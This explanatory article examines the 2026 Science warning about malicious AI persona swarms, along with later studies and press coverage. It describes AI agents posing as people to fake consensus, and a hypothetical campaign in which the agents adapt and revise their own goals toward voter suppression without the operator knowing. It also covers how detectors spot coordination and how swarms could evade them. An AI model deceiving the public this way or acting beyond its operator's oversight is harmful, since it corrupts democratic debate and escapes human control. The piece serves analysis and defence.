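# The January 2026 Science warning that AI persona swarms could manipulate elections

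## What does the January 2026 Science paper claim?

A malicious AI swarm is a set of AI programs that pose as many different people online and work together to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 22 January 2026, volume 391, pages 354 to 357), Schroeder, Cha and 20 colleagues warn that a single operator could run thousands of these false identities at once and use them to fake public agreement. They think swarms could weaken elections and public debate, and they want platforms and governments to have defences in place before the next important votes.

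The article is a Policy Forum in *Science*. Ruhl, Posner and Ricketts, in *Engaging policy in science writing*, quote instructions from the journal's publisher that a Policy Forum should analyse what recent results mean for policy, or discuss how science and society meet, and that "Opinion is acceptable but other views should be acknowledged". Editors work on these articles and often send them to outside reviewers. Ruhl and his co-authors read all 220 Policy Forums from 2011 to 2015 and found that about 40% made no proposal, while about 27% made a definite proposal and named who should act and how. The swarm article belongs in the second group because it calls for particular steps from platforms, regulators and AI laboratories.

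The paper is an expert judgement based on fifteen references, several of them to the authors' own earlier studies. It contains no new data, and the authors did not build or release a swarm or count existing ones. Its conclusions are only as reliable as the cited studies and the inferences that connect them.

### The basic terms

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text until it can write and converse. If someone asks an LLM for a post attacking a tax plan, it writes the post and stops. An AI agent is an LLM with memory, tools and a goal, so it can take a series of actions without step-by-step instructions. An agent told to build opposition to the tax plan could read a local forum, join a conversation, note which of its comments drew replies, and return the next day with better ones.

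A persona is an invented identity that an account posts under, with a name, a history, opinions and a writing style. Personas predate AI, and troll farms, which pay people to post under false identities, have maintained them by hand for years. "Botnet" usually means a collection of hijacked computers, but in discussions of elections it means a set of fake social media accounts that one source runs, typically using a script to post much the same message from all of them.

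"Influence operation" is the broadest of these terms. It covers any organised, usually concealed effort to shape what a public believes, discusses or does, whether or not it involves AI, bots or falsehoods.

"Coordinated inauthentic behaviour" is a narrower term, used in platforms' rules, for accounts that work together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, which governs Facebook and Instagram, defines it as a sophisticated form of deception in which "false identities are central to the operation" and the operators try to evade detection or look authentic. Meta applies the rule whatever the accounts post, so a network of invented citizens breaks it even if everything they write is true. The *Science* article similarly recommends that defenders look for hidden coordination and mostly avoid judging whether each message is true, because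 otherwise some central body would have to decide what is true for everyone.

### The argument

Schroeder and colleagues place swarms in a short history of media and power. Printing let people circulate ideas that challenged the state, and broadcasting later turned most people into an audience for a few speakers. Social media let ordinary people speak publicly again but also polarised them. By the time generative AI arrived, domestic politicians and foreign governments were already exploiting that polarisation.

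The argument begins with a 2016 Twitter campaign by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff posed as Americans. Just 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content, and researchers who later studied it detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues use the episode to show the limits of human labour: staff cost money, can post only so fast, and can try only so many versions of a message.

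They do not say that the campaign failed entirely for technical reasons, and they point out that it also aimed to spread distrust. Still, the example supports two readings. The agency may have had too few people, or posts from strangers may rarely change a vote. If the second is right, an operator with a million AI writers would produce far more text and get about the same result. The article doesn't settle which reading is right, but much of its later argument relies on the first.

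LLMs remove the limit that human labour placed on influence operations because they write tailored text cheaply, and open-source releases let more people use them. The paper cites research in which raters found AI-written falsehoods more human-like than those written by people. It also cites a study of propagandists who used generative tools to produce more without losing credibility.

The paper also cites a laboratory experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with an LLM shifted deep-seated beliefs. This evidence fits the paper's warning less well than it first seems to, because the LLM talked people *out of* conspiracy theories. Researchers do not yet know whether an AI can talk people into false beliefs equally well, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which calls for more tests of AI persuasion under realistic conditions.

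Low-cost text alone would only let an operator's botnet post more. A swarm also needs coordination. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, a companion essay for general readers, Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst liken the older botnet to a megaphone and the swarm to "a coordinated social organism". Agents that can remember, plan and communicate could divide up the work of a campaign, stay in a community for months, and change their approach when an audience reacts badly. The operator could test many wordings at once and have every agent adopt the most effective one. The accounts would differ in tone, slang and timing, which would make them harder to detect with software that looks for copied text or synchronised posting.

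The operator of a swarm can use it to create synthetic consensus, the false impression that many independent people agree. People judge an opinion partly by who else seems to hold it. If a nurse in one group and a retired soldier in another both voice the same doubt about a ballot count, the doubt looks widespread, even if one operator invented both. The paper describes further harms that could follow, including mass harassment of public figures and a loss of trust in courts and electoral commissions.

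These harms depend on the platforms as well as on the swarm. The authors expect them especially where recommendation systems, advertising markets and moderation practices reward coordinated messages of unclear origin, and where companies earn more from engagement than from authenticity. They say most large social media platforms now work this way. Companies have a reason to ignore fake accounts, which can inflate the activity figures that bring in revenue. But companies also lose money if disgusted users leave, so the authors expect platforms to step in at some point, probably to keep manipulation at a tolerable level rather than eliminate it.

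The researchers propose several partial defences because they do not expect any one of them to be enough. These include constant monitoring for suspicious coordination, better evidence of whether a real person runs an account, a network of independent bodies that publish findings about influence operations, and rules that make fake engagement unprofitable. Together, the measures are meant to make manipulation more expensive and easier to discover. The researchers want work to begin within "the next few years" and before "key political future events". They expect resistance because some of the politicians who would have to pass the rules benefit from manipulation, and technology companies may put growth ahead of safety or fear a partisan backlash.

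### How firmly the authors commit themselves

The article's title uses the word "can", and the text mostly keeps to that level of confidence. Schroeder and colleagues call the routes from swarms to democratic harm "conditional claims". They write that the ultimate impact of swarms is "not predetermined" and will depend on platform design, market incentives, media institutions and political actors.

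They also name opposing trends. The public is growing more sceptical of unverified content, interest in accountable journalism has revived, and some users are moving to smaller communities or relying more on verified outlets. The paper also identifies possible drawbacks to these trends. Private groups may be more civil and provide more context than open feeds, but their members may meet fewer people who disagree with them. A return to established outlets could reduce noise, but it could also shift attention back to celebrities and political elites and leave ordinary people less visible.

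The hedging makes the forecast hard to check. The article gives no probability for any of the harms and no date by which a swarm should have appeared or an election should have been harmed. If nothing happens for five years, the authors could fairly reply that the conditions were not met or that the countertrends prevented the harms.

### What is happening now and what is projection

The paper distinguishes documented trends from projections, as the authors say, but the distinction is easy to miss because the two often share a paragraph and projections are sometimes written in the present tense. The definition of a swarm, for instance, describes agents that keep persistent identities and adapt in real time, as if someone had already observed such a system in use.

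Several of the paper's claims describe the present. LLMs can write persuasive text at scale. Deepfakes, which are fabricated but realistic images, audio or video, appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. Private firms sell fake engagement and whole influence operations at low prices. A pro-Kremlin group of websites known as the Pravda network duplicates articles across hundreds of domains that few people visit. The paper infers that the network's real audience is the software that collects text for AI models, a tactic it calls LLM grooming. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on how the sites look and not on any admission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also classes the use of AI in influence operations as confirmed.

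The paper's description of AI swarms is a projection. It says a single adversary "could" control thousands of personas. It also projects that these agents could run millions of small tests on their audience, that a false appearance of majority opinion could change what citizens believe, and that, in the most extreme case, the public could come to accept a postponed election. The paper gives no example of any of these happening.

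A few sentences in the paper go beyond the evidence given with them, such as "This leap, from human- to AI-driven influence operations, is underway". That is true in the sense that propagandists use AI, but it is unproven that AI runs the propaganda. Marcus and colleagues go further in their essay, where they describe swarms as "now emerging" and write "This is not hypothetical". Their example is a Russia-linked bot farm that the US Department of Justice said it had disrupted in July 2024, with 968 accounts on X impersonating Americans. They call that operation "AI-enhanced" but give no sign that its accounts planned or adapted without people.

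In October 2026, Schroeder and Kunst, the first and last names on the *Science* article, published a study of the risk in Africa with 13 co-authors. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) states that there is "currently no clear evidence" of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale. It also distinguishes swarms more sharply than the *Science* article did, excluding both large volumes of AI-written political content and human operators who use AI to manage many accounts. By that standard, the deepfakes of 2024 do not count, and the bot farm would count only if someone showed that its accounts could adapt and organise themselves with less human direction.

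The October paper predicts that operations combining people and AI will come first, and calls them the most immediate concern. People supply local knowledge, political judgement and accounts that others already trust, while the AI translates, produces variations on a message and helps keep the personas consistent. An influencer might pick one of a hundred machine-written posts, change a few words, and publish it under a real name. Because the influencer is a real person, the account would pass a check for whether a human is behind it.

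## Who wrote the paper, and how did it reach the press?

Daniel Thilo Schroeder and Jonas R. Kunst, who led the *Science* article, both work in Norway. Schroeder is a research scientist at SINTEF, a research institute, and spent much of his doctorate on the conspiracy theory that 5G phone masts spread COVID-19. In a June 2026 SINTEF feature, *Researcher warns against the influence of malicious AI swarms*, he uses the term "digital forest fire" for a falsehood that spreads quickly online and leads to real-world harm. SINTEF's example is from Huancavelica, Peru, where local media reported that villagers held eight technicians captive in June 2020 and demanded the removal of telecommunications antennas. Kunst, a communication researcher, is a professor at BI Norwegian Business School and helps lead its centre for democracy and information integrity.

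Seven of the 22 authors list a psychology department. They include Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who helped run the experiment in which conversations with an LLM reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and Sander van der Linden, who studies how to warn people about a manipulation tactic before they encounter it. Andrea Baronchelli, Nicholas Christakis, David Garcia and Frank Schweitzer study how behaviour spreads through groups and networks. The computer scientists include Meeyoung Cha, Kevin Leyton-Brown, Dawn Song and Filippo Menczer, whose group at Indiana University develops methods for finding bots and coordinated accounts.

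Four of the authors are well known outside their fields. Maria Ressa is a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize and runs the news site Rappler. Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister and now works for its foreign ministry. Nick Bostrom is the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the dangers of very powerful AI a public topic, and Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist who has argued for years that LLMs are less capable than their makers claim. Bostrom and Marcus disagree about a great deal, so their both signing the paper is informative. A swarm needs only AI that can hold a conversation and stick to a plan, not superhuman AI, so someone can worry about swarms while doubting most other forecasts about the technology.

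Some relevant people are not among the authors. No author lists a social media company or an election authority as an employer, and only Garcia lists a politics department. The author list also does not include the researchers who measured the effect of Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign.

The order of the names is a poor guide to who did what. Schroeder and colleagues state that Schroeder and Kunst contributed equally and that the third through second-to-last names are in alphabetical order. They don't explain why Cha comes second. They also disclose that they used Grammarly, OpenAI's o3 model and Claude to improve the manuscript's language.

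The author list adds some credibility, because the argument covers software, crowd psychology and journalism, which is more than one specialist can check, and people from each field signed it. Ressa and Tang also have practical experience, Ressa as a target of online harassment campaigns and Tang as a minister who had to deal with disinformation.

The 22 co-authors' agreement is weaker evidence than 22 separate findings would be. According to the paper, a crowd can outperform an expert when its members judge independently, but the advantage shrinks when they influence one another. Co-authors do influence one another, because they have to settle on wording that everyone can accept. Nobody published the 22 authors' individual estimates, so there is no way to tell whether Bostrom and Pennycook, for example, think the harms are equally likely.

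Seven of the paper's 15 references have at least one of its 22 authors as a co-author. Those seven support much of the argument specific to swarms, including how AI agents form shared norms, how fake accounts infiltrate a community, and how a committed minority can change a group's conventions. This overlap is partly because the authors are the specialists on these subjects, but it means that a reader who trusts the paper for both its authors and its citations is partly relying on the same people for both. None of the 22 co-authored the cited studies of real propaganda, which cover the 2016 Twitter campaign and a state-backed operation that adopted AI.

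Of the Science paper's 22 authors, only Schroeder and Kunst also worked on the October 2026 study of Africa. Their new co-authors include researchers at Makerere University in Kampala, OsloMet in Oslo and the Chr. Michelsen Institute in Bergen. The Africa study has fewer famous names and is more careful than the Science paper about what exists today.

### Declared interests

Two authors declare business interests. Leyton-Brown consults for AI21 Labs, which develops LLMs, is an affiliate of the auction consultancy Auctionomics, and advises OneChronos, a trading company. Ressa co-founded Rappler and is its chief executive. She also founded The Nerve, described in the declaration as "a data forensics and research consultancy".

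The Nerve is the more relevant of these because it searches data for signs of manipulation, and could win work if governments and platforms adopt the constant monitoring that the paper recommends. But the company probably didn't shape that recommendation, because the 2025 draft, which doesn't list Ressa as an author, already called for constant monitoring and an observatory. One later addition does relate to her profession. The published article names investigative journalism and whistleblowers as sources of evidence for the observatory, whereas the draft mentioned only reports from "civil-society labs". Ressa, another author or an editor may have suggested this.

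Leyton-Brown's link to AI21 Labs would, if anything, give him a reason to resist one of the paper's proposals, that leading AI laboratories submit their models to standard tests of persuasiveness. Such tests require time and money from developers.

The authors have another interest, which falls outside the declaration because it involves no company. They ask for independent researchers to have access to platform data, for governments and technology firms to fund measurement of AI misuse, and for academic groups to help run the observatory. Most of the authors are academics who could benefit from all of this. Their requests may still be right. Schroeder told SINTEF that the major platforms have closed the channels through which researchers used to collect data, and someone has to measure AI misuse. But since researchers would tend to favour these measures anyway, the case for them should rest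 on the reasons given.

### From the 2025 draft to the published article

The authors posted a draft in June 2025 on arXiv, a server where researchers share papers before a journal publishes them. City St George's, University of London, where Baronchelli works, keeps a second copy of the draft in its online repository. This copy has caused some confusion because it is labelled "accepted version", which normally means the text that a journal has agreed to publish after review.

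City's file is mislabelled. It lists 21 authors, omitting Ressa, has a placeholder instead of the journal's identifier, and gives 16 May 2025 as the access date for some references. Its wording matches the arXiv draft apart from small details such as Tang's job title. The mistake is hard to notice because City's catalogue entry lists all 22 authors and gives the published abstract. A later arXiv version follows the *Science* text almost word for word and includes Ressa's declaration, so it is the better choice for anyone without access to the journal.

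Readers of City's file will get a different impression of what the authors believe. The table compares Schroeder and colleagues' wording in the draft with their wording in *Science*.

| Subject | Draft, June 2025 | *Science*, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of swarms | "an imminent development" | "a disruptive threat is emerging" |
| One adversary with thousands of personas | "can operate" | "could operate" |
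| Time needed to fake a majority | "within days" | No time given |
| Real users mistaken for bots | Will "inevitably" happen | May happen |
| AI agents that answer propaganda | Defenders "must harness" AI | "perhaps the most perilous countermeasure" |
| AI Influence Observatory | UN-backed, with state delegates on its board | A network of academic groups, NGOs and multilateral institutions |
| Disclosure by companies | Within 24 hours, whether an account is human or automated | Promptly, when an account is flagged for coordinated inauthentic behaviour |

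The proposed observatory changed the most between the draft and the published article. The draft described a central body that would issue rapid advisories, rank each incident by its likely harm to civic life, and keep a public database of confirmed operations. Its board would have included technologists, civil society groups and rotating delegates from UN member states. The published plan spreads the work across independent organisations and rejects "top-down reputational penalties". The authors give no reason for the change. A plausible explanation is that a rotating board would eventually include governments that run influence operations themselves. This would fit with the published article being much franker than the draft about politicians who profit from manipulation.

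The authors also toned down the urgency. The draft opened by stating that manipulation of public opinion "has entered a dangerous new phase", called for urgent action, and ended by comparing its appeal to a recent scientific warning about mirror life, a hypothetical kind of organism built from mirror images of natural molecules. The *Science* article includes none of this.

The revision did not make every claim more cautious. The draft contained the sentence "Field experiments still find modest, if any, attitude shifts", which is one of the best reasons to doubt that swarms would change many minds. The published article keeps the finding about the 2016 campaign but drops that broader concession. The authors had to shorten the text and cut its references from 58 to 15, so they may have dropped it for lack of space. But they also added a sentence saying that the leap from human-driven to AI-driven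 influence operations "is underway".

They also dropped the draft's forecast that human operators would go on steering swarms in the near term, with the agents adapting only within limits, and that control would shift towards the AI over time. Many readers of the *Science* article are likely to wonder what a swarm would look like in its early years, and the forecast would have answered that. Schroeder and Kunst returned to the idea in their October study, predicting that operations combining people and AI would come first.

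### How the story spread

National newspapers and magazines covered the article on 22 January 2026, the day it appeared. *Science* gives reporters a press package and, like other large journals, usually lets them see papers early if they agree to hold their stories until publication, which would explain the speed. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes the journal, put out a news release the same day. SINTEF's register of its researchers' output lists it under "Interview" as Schroeder (2026), *Malicious AI swarms pose emergent threats to democracy*.

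The register is a useful guide to the coverage, but it credits the Guardian's story, *Experts warn of threat to democracy from 'AI bot swarms'*, to Booth, Schroeder and Kunst (2026). Robert Booth is the Guardian's journalist, and the other two are the researchers in the story. According to the summary line, the technology could disrupt the 2028 US presidential election, but the *Science* article doesn't mention that election.

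The summary of WIRED's *AI-Powered Disinformation Swarms Are Coming for Democracy* (2026) describes AI disinformation as "virtually impossible to detect", which goes further than the paper. Schroeder and his co-authors expect a continuing contest between detection and evasion, and they admit that detectors will make mistakes. But they still make constant detection their first line of defence, which suggests they don't think detection is hopeless.

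The university releases that carry a date came afterwards. BI Norwegian Business School, Kunst's employer, announced a "new existential threat from artificial intelligence" in *AI swarms threaten democracy* (2026), dated 23 January. The word "existential" doesn't appear in the *Science* article. BI also described swarms as if they were already at work, writing that they "stay embedded in online communities for years", while the paper says that they "can persist" over "long timescales". BI miscounted the authors too, since its description adds up to 20.

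BI also shifted the emphasis when it described the remedies. Its release carried the subheading "Simulation may be the best defense", referring to the proposal to build artificial social networks and test detectors against swarms inside them. In the paper, simulation supports detection, and the authors use the phrase "among the most promising" only for better evidence of who is behind an account.

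Other institutions stayed closer to the paper's text. The Max Planck Society's *AI "swarms" could quietly threaten democracy* kept to "could" for the main claims and explained the role of platforms that profit from engagement. It also quoted Cha, who recalled watching misinformation cross borders as fast as the virus during the pandemic and said swarms could make that danger worse. In the University of Konstanz's *The next generation of disinformation* (2026), Garcia argued that behavioural scientists should study AI agents in large groups, not just one chatbot at a time, because new risks can arise when many agents interact.

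These two releases share whole sentences with each other and with a third from City St George's. All three contain the line that future influence operations may look less like "copy-paste bots" and more like "coordinated communities". Universities often adapt a common text when their researchers publish together, and there is nothing improper in this. The press offices were reusing the same description of one paper, though someone who read all three releases might think each institution had assessed the threat separately.

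The German technology site heise online followed the Konstanz release closely but introduced an error. Its article *AI swarm attacks* says that people often rate AI-written misinformation as more credible than human writing. The *Science* article says that raters found AI-written falsehoods more *human-like*, which does not necessarily make them more credible.

The University of British Columbia (UBC), where Leyton-Brown works, changed the article's meaning the most, turning a hope about AI governance into a warning about an attack. Schroeder and colleagues end their article with the hope that, if people act now, coming elections could become "a proving ground for, rather than a setback to, democratic AI governance", meaning that elections could show that democracies are able to govern AI. UBC wrote in *AI swarms could hijack democracy—without anyone noticing* that the next election "could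 be the proving ground for this technology", and that the question is "whether we'll spot the invasion before it's too late".

The same release states that "Full-scale AI swarms remain theoretical", which is clearer on that point than anything in the *Science* article. It then weakens this statement by presenting deepfakes and fabricated news outlets as early warning signs that influenced election debates in four countries. The paper says only that deepfakes appeared in those countries' campaigns and, separately, that fabricated outlets now influence debates. The 2025 draft gave climate policy and foreign aid as examples of those debates, so the authors were not thinking only of elections.

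A week after publication, UBC's science faculty issued a longer version of the first release, *AI swarms could hijack democracy—without anyone noticing* (2026). It left out the reference to an invasion but kept the altered reference to a proving ground. It also quoted Kunst as saying "We're not predicting outcomes", a qualification that was missing from the first release but also appears in the UBC computer science department's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy*.

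People other than journalists also made the claims stronger. Universities normally show researchers a press release before publishing it, so some of the authors may have approved these lines. Three of them also wrote for the public. In an essay posted on Marcus's newsletter soon after the *Science* article, he and colleagues described swarms as already emerging and supported this with recent examples that are not in the paper. The essay's subtitle, "When AI Can Fake Majorities, Democracy Slips Away", omits all of the paper's conditions.

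Press coverage of the paper soon included the essay. Newton, writing for The Debrief, a science and technology site, quoted the essay's line about one operator speaking "through thousands of masks" before turning to the recommendations in *Science*. Three people wrote the essay, and the other 19 who signed the *Science* article are not responsible for the essay's firmer claims, but readers can't easily see that when a story quotes both texts.

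Interviews continued into the spring. SINTEF's register lists Radio Ecoshock's *AI SWARMS* (2026), broadcast on 11 February and subtitled "we are not ready", and an interview of 24 March, *How AI swarms manipulate public opinion and how to fend them off* (2026). The summary of the March interview states as fact that swarms are "More effective than traditional bots" and that they "flood the public sphere". Two months earlier, the *Science* article had said that swarms *could* achieve effects that older operations cannot match in speed or cost, and no one had since compared a working swarm with a botnet on a real platform.

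By June, when SINTEF published its feature, Schroeder was using the attention to press for access to platform data, which he argued researchers needed to study swarms. SINTEF also repeated his remark to the Guardian that it is "just frightening" how easily someone can "vibe code" small bot armies, meaning build them by describing the software to an AI that writes the code. Researchers can test that claim without waiting for an election.

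## How does an AI swarm differ from a botnet?

The accounts in a botnet repeat a script, whereas the accounts in an AI swarm could hold conversations and change their approach without waiting for a person. In *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

1. The agents keep lasting identities and memories.
2. They pursue shared objectives but vary their tone and content.
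3. They adapt in real time to engagement, to cues from the platform and to people's replies.
4. They need very little human oversight.
5. They can operate on more than one platform.

Before LLMs, influence operations mostly relied on paid staff or on bots, which *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes as often repetitive and poor at conversation. Much of what outsiders know about daily work in a troll farm comes from *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, the U.S. Department of Justice's 2018 indictment of the Russian agency that ran the 2016 Twitter campaign. Its allegations are not court findings, but they are detailed enough to show which of the five properties are new.

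### Which parts of the definition are new?

An account in a scripted botnet may have a name and a photograph, but it keeps no record of past exchanges. If a user replies, the script ignores the reply or posts another stock line. Troll farms already had lasting identities. Prosecutors alleged that the Russian agency's staff created hundreds of accounts and tried to turn some of their invented Americans into leaders of public opinion, with employees each running several personas.

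Botnets are easy to coordinate because every account takes its text from the same source, but the repetition exposes them. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Puppets or partners?* as a trade-off between scale and stealth, since an operator who wanted volume had to use templates, and software could spot the identical posts. Troll farms could vary their content because people wrote it, and they also divided up the work. Linvill and Warren (2020) sorted the Russian agency's Twitter accounts into five types in *Troll Factories*, including Right Troll, Left Troll and Hashtag Gamer, and found that the agency used the accounts within each type consistently.

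A botnet changes its message only when someone rewrites the script. The Russian agency adapted all the time, but only as fast as its staff could work. It had a data analysis department, and staff "tracked the performance of content they posted", according to the indictment, as quoted by the American television station WTVR (2018). They also learned from conversation. In 2016 a real activist, who believed the staff were fellow Americans, advised them to concentrate on "purple states", where the two main parties are close. Prosecutors alleged that the staff then commonly used that phrase in directing their work.

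A troll farm and a swarm differ most in how much human oversight they need. By July 2016, the Internet Research Agency had more than eighty employees on its American project. They worked day and night shifts to match US time zones and had lists of US holidays so that their personas would post suitable things on the right dates. A scripted botnet already meets the part of the swarm definition that calls for little human oversight, because it does so little.

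The agency's American project also worked across platforms, covering YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. A troll farm therefore has most of the properties on the list, but it relies on people to do the work and adapts slowly.

### The five capabilities

Schroeder and colleagues also list five technical advances that they think matter for influence operations. They present most of the ways a swarm would use these advances as possibilities.

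The first difference is that a swarm could coordinate without constant orders. A botnet's commands flow from one source to every account. Agents in a swarm could respond to their own surroundings and synchronise with a central node only occasionally, so investigators would have no steady stream of commands to trace. The paper describes this as something an adversary "could" do. Its claims are more tentative about a later stage, in which the agents form their own norms and drift from the operator's instructions. Those claims are based on research on groups of AI agents, not on a known campaign.

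Infiltration means finding the communities most open to a message and joining them with appeals that suit their beliefs. The paper says swarms can do this and cites research on how fake accounts win followers. It evidently treats the tools as available, but it doesn't report that a swarm has used them on a real community.

Human-like mimicry is the best supported of the five, at least for text, because the paper cites the ratings of AI-written falsehoods. The paper also argues that mimicry can get a swarm past older detection software, which is plausible, but it cites no trial of a swarm against such software.

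Self-optimisation, which means testing many wordings and spreading the best one, is the most speculative difference. The paper says only that swarms "may" do this. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledged in their 2025 draft that agents cannot improve without feedback they can measure. Platforms supply plenty of likes and replies, but a like doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, let alone their vote. A swarm could therefore become very good at provoking reactions without becoming more persuasive.

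The last capability is constant presence. Scripted bots have run all night for years, but a swarm could also use the time to become a familiar part of a community and slowly change how its members talk. The authors say agents "can" do this over long periods, but they also call the technology emerging, so nobody could have observed it yet.

### The stricter definition of October 2026

The January definition is hard to apply to a real case, because it doesn't say how much memory, adaptation or independence is enough. In their October paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues offer a version that they want researchers to be able to test. It has five dimensions, and an operation can have more or less of each:

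- **Multiplicity:** there are several agents or personas, not one system producing text.
- **Coordination:** their actions serve a shared campaign objective, even if the personas look independent.
- **Persistence:** they keep an identity, a memory or an assigned role over time.
- **Adaptation:** they change their behaviour in response to engagement, counter-messages or political events.
- **Collective agency:** the system can share information, divide up tasks and revise its tactics with less continuous human direction than a conventional operation needs.

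This definition is looser than the January wording in some respects. It no longer mentions multiple platforms, it allows a lasting role instead of a lasting identity, and it requires "some degree of operational autonomy" instead of minimal oversight. It is strict because it requires collective agency and lists things that don't count as swarms. For example, fake accounts that repost centrally issued messages on a fixed schedule are not a swarm, however many there are.

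The authors also arrange AI-enabled operations on a ladder with four levels.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI-assisted content | Writes, translates, summarises or varies messages | Run the campaign and the accounts |
| 2. Coordinated personas | Helps many accounts keep distinct identities while pushing aligned content | Direct most of what the accounts do |
| 3. Adaptive multi-agent campaign | Responds to engagement, changes messages or targets, and coordinates the accounts | Supervise less |
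| 4. Goal-revising swarm | Also changes intermediate objectives and redistributes tasks to keep the campaign going | May set only the overall aim |

In a hypothetical case, a town is about to hold a referendum on a tram line, and a company that owns car parks secretly hires a consultant to defeat the proposal.

At level one, the consultant asks an LLM for a hundred ways to say the tram costs too much. Her staff pick the best ones and post them from a few fake accounts. When residents start worrying about shops closing during construction, an employee has to notice and ask for new text.

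At level two, the consultant has forty invented residents, including a baker who fears losing customers and a retired bus driver who thinks buses are good enough. The AI keeps each one's history and writing style consistent, so the baker's posts don't contradict each other about her two children. But the consultant still decides every morning what the forty should talk about. If the argument about cost is failing, the AI keeps making it until the consultant reads the replies and changes the plan.

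At level three, the consultant tells the system to reduce support for the tram and mostly leaves it alone. The agents detect that posts about cost get no response while the baker's complaints about parking start long discussions, so other personas begin to complain about parking in their own words. When a moderator removes three of the accounts, the remaining agents start posting in the groups where those three were active. The agents have changed tactics several times without the consultant's involvement, but they are still pursuing the objective she gave them.

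At level four, the agents find that almost nobody is changing sides. They give up on persuasion and adopt a new intermediate objective of making the tram's supporters think the result is certain, so that they don't vote. The overall aim is the same, but the consultant didn't choose this method and may not know about it, and the car park company that paid for an argument about trams is now responsible for a campaign to keep people from voting.

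The paper describes level four as speculative. It is less clear about where swarms begin. Only level four has "swarm" in its name, but elsewhere the paper does not require an operation to revise its goals to count as a swarm. The tram campaign at level three has all five dimensions, so it makes sense to count operations as swarms from level three up.

### Is the difference one of kind or degree?

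Marcus and colleagues, in their essay for general readers, treat swarms as different in kind from earlier botnets. Schroeder makes the same contrast in a comment that UBC published: "Instead of repeating a script, swarms iterate". The October paper calls swarms a "qualitative leap" beyond traditional botnets, but it also describes their properties as matters of degree, which seems to count against a difference in kind.

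Both descriptions can be right, because they involve different comparisons. A swarm differs in kind from a scripted botnet, since even ten thousand copies of a script can't answer a question about the tram's route. Its difference from a troll farm is mostly one of degree. The Russian agency had personas, specialised accounts, performance data and a presence on several platforms, and a swarm would do the same work faster and with far fewer people.

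Operators had to choose between many crude accounts and a few convincing ones because they had limited labour. A swarm would remove the need to choose. It would also leave fewer people for investigators to find. The 2018 indictment names thirteen individuals and gives job descriptions for most of them, whereas a person running a swarm might work alone.

*Puppets or partners?*, by Kunst, Schroeder and 13 co-authors, classifies operations differently, by whether the identities are real and whether the words are automated. Botnets have fake identities and automated words, troll farms have fake identities and human words, and grassroots campaigns have real people writing for themselves. The paper calls the remaining combination, real people posting text that an AI wrote for a hidden organiser, "cyborg propaganda". A swarm would fall into the same category as a botnet because the classification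 ignores how independently the software acts, which makes the boundary between them look less important. The paper also notes that researchers were already struggling in 2016 and 2017 with accounts that were partly human and partly automated, so the line between person and bot was blurred well before LLMs.

"Minimal human oversight" is the vaguest part of the January definition. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, owners write files that set out their agents' beliefs, personalities and posting rules. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), some owners probably give their agents much more latitude than others. Suppose the consultant writes two hundred pages of instructions for every situation she can imagine, then stops supervising her forty residents. She has still decided nearly everything they do. A useful measure of autonomy would have to cover both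 how much people decide in advance and how often they intervene later.

### Could an outsider tell level two from level three?

An outsider who can see only the posts usually can't tell an AI swarm from a botnet. In both versions of the tram campaign, the outsider would see forty distinct residents drop the argument about cost and start complaining about parking. The only difference is whether the consultant or the software decided on the change.

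In Stuff's *swarms of ai bots can sway people* (2026), Menczer, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, argues that agents with a common objective often reveal it through their timing, their movement through a network and the direction of their stories, even when they write differently. These patterns help show that accounts are connected, but not who is directing them, since a person with a plan for the day could produce the same patterns.

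The October paper proposes signs to look for in single accounts, the network and the whole system. Outsiders with platform data could check whether a persona stays consistent, or whether many accounts reframe an issue at the same moment. The signs that best separate the two levels, such as agents sharing information with one another and reallocating tasks, are harder to see. One suggestion is to watch how the work is divided after a platform removes some accounts. A very fast reorganisation would point towards software, but a slow one would prove little, because an operator can build in delays.

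*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) is the most direct attempt so far to separate agents acting on their own from agents that people were prompting. The software behind most Moltbook agents wakes them on a regular schedule, typically every four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals and that human intervention would make the intervals less regular. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough for Li to class them as autonomous, 54.8% posted irregularly enough to suggest human influence, and 29.9% were ambiguous.

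Li could partly check the method when Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours, because owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after it returned, 87.7% had irregular timing, as one would expect if they had attentive owners. Promotional language and similar markers in the content did not predict which accounts had regular timing. Li also found four accounts that produced about a third of all comments in the early period, at first with a telltale 12-second gap. Their comments were *more* varied than those of a typical account, so a fairly crude operation can evidently produce varied writing.

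The method worked because Li knew the schedule. A covert operator wouldn't publish one, and Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to vary their posting times deliberately. Li's test would class such a swarm as human-influenced. To show that a campaign had reached level three, investigators would probably need evidence from inside it, such as the operator's instructions and a record of which changes the agents made without being told to.

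Platforms don't need that evidence to act. Meta's rule against coordinated inauthentic behaviour applies to forty invented residents whether the consultant or her software chose parking as the subject. The distinction matters more for judging the forecast in the *Science* paper, because finding a network of convincing AI personas in an election might not show that the swarms it described had arrived.

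## Can groups of AI agents coordinate on their own?

Several simulations since 2024 have shown that groups of AI agents can settle on shared habits and support one another without anyone directing each move. These simulations don't show that such groups can change what real people think, because any audience they included was also software.

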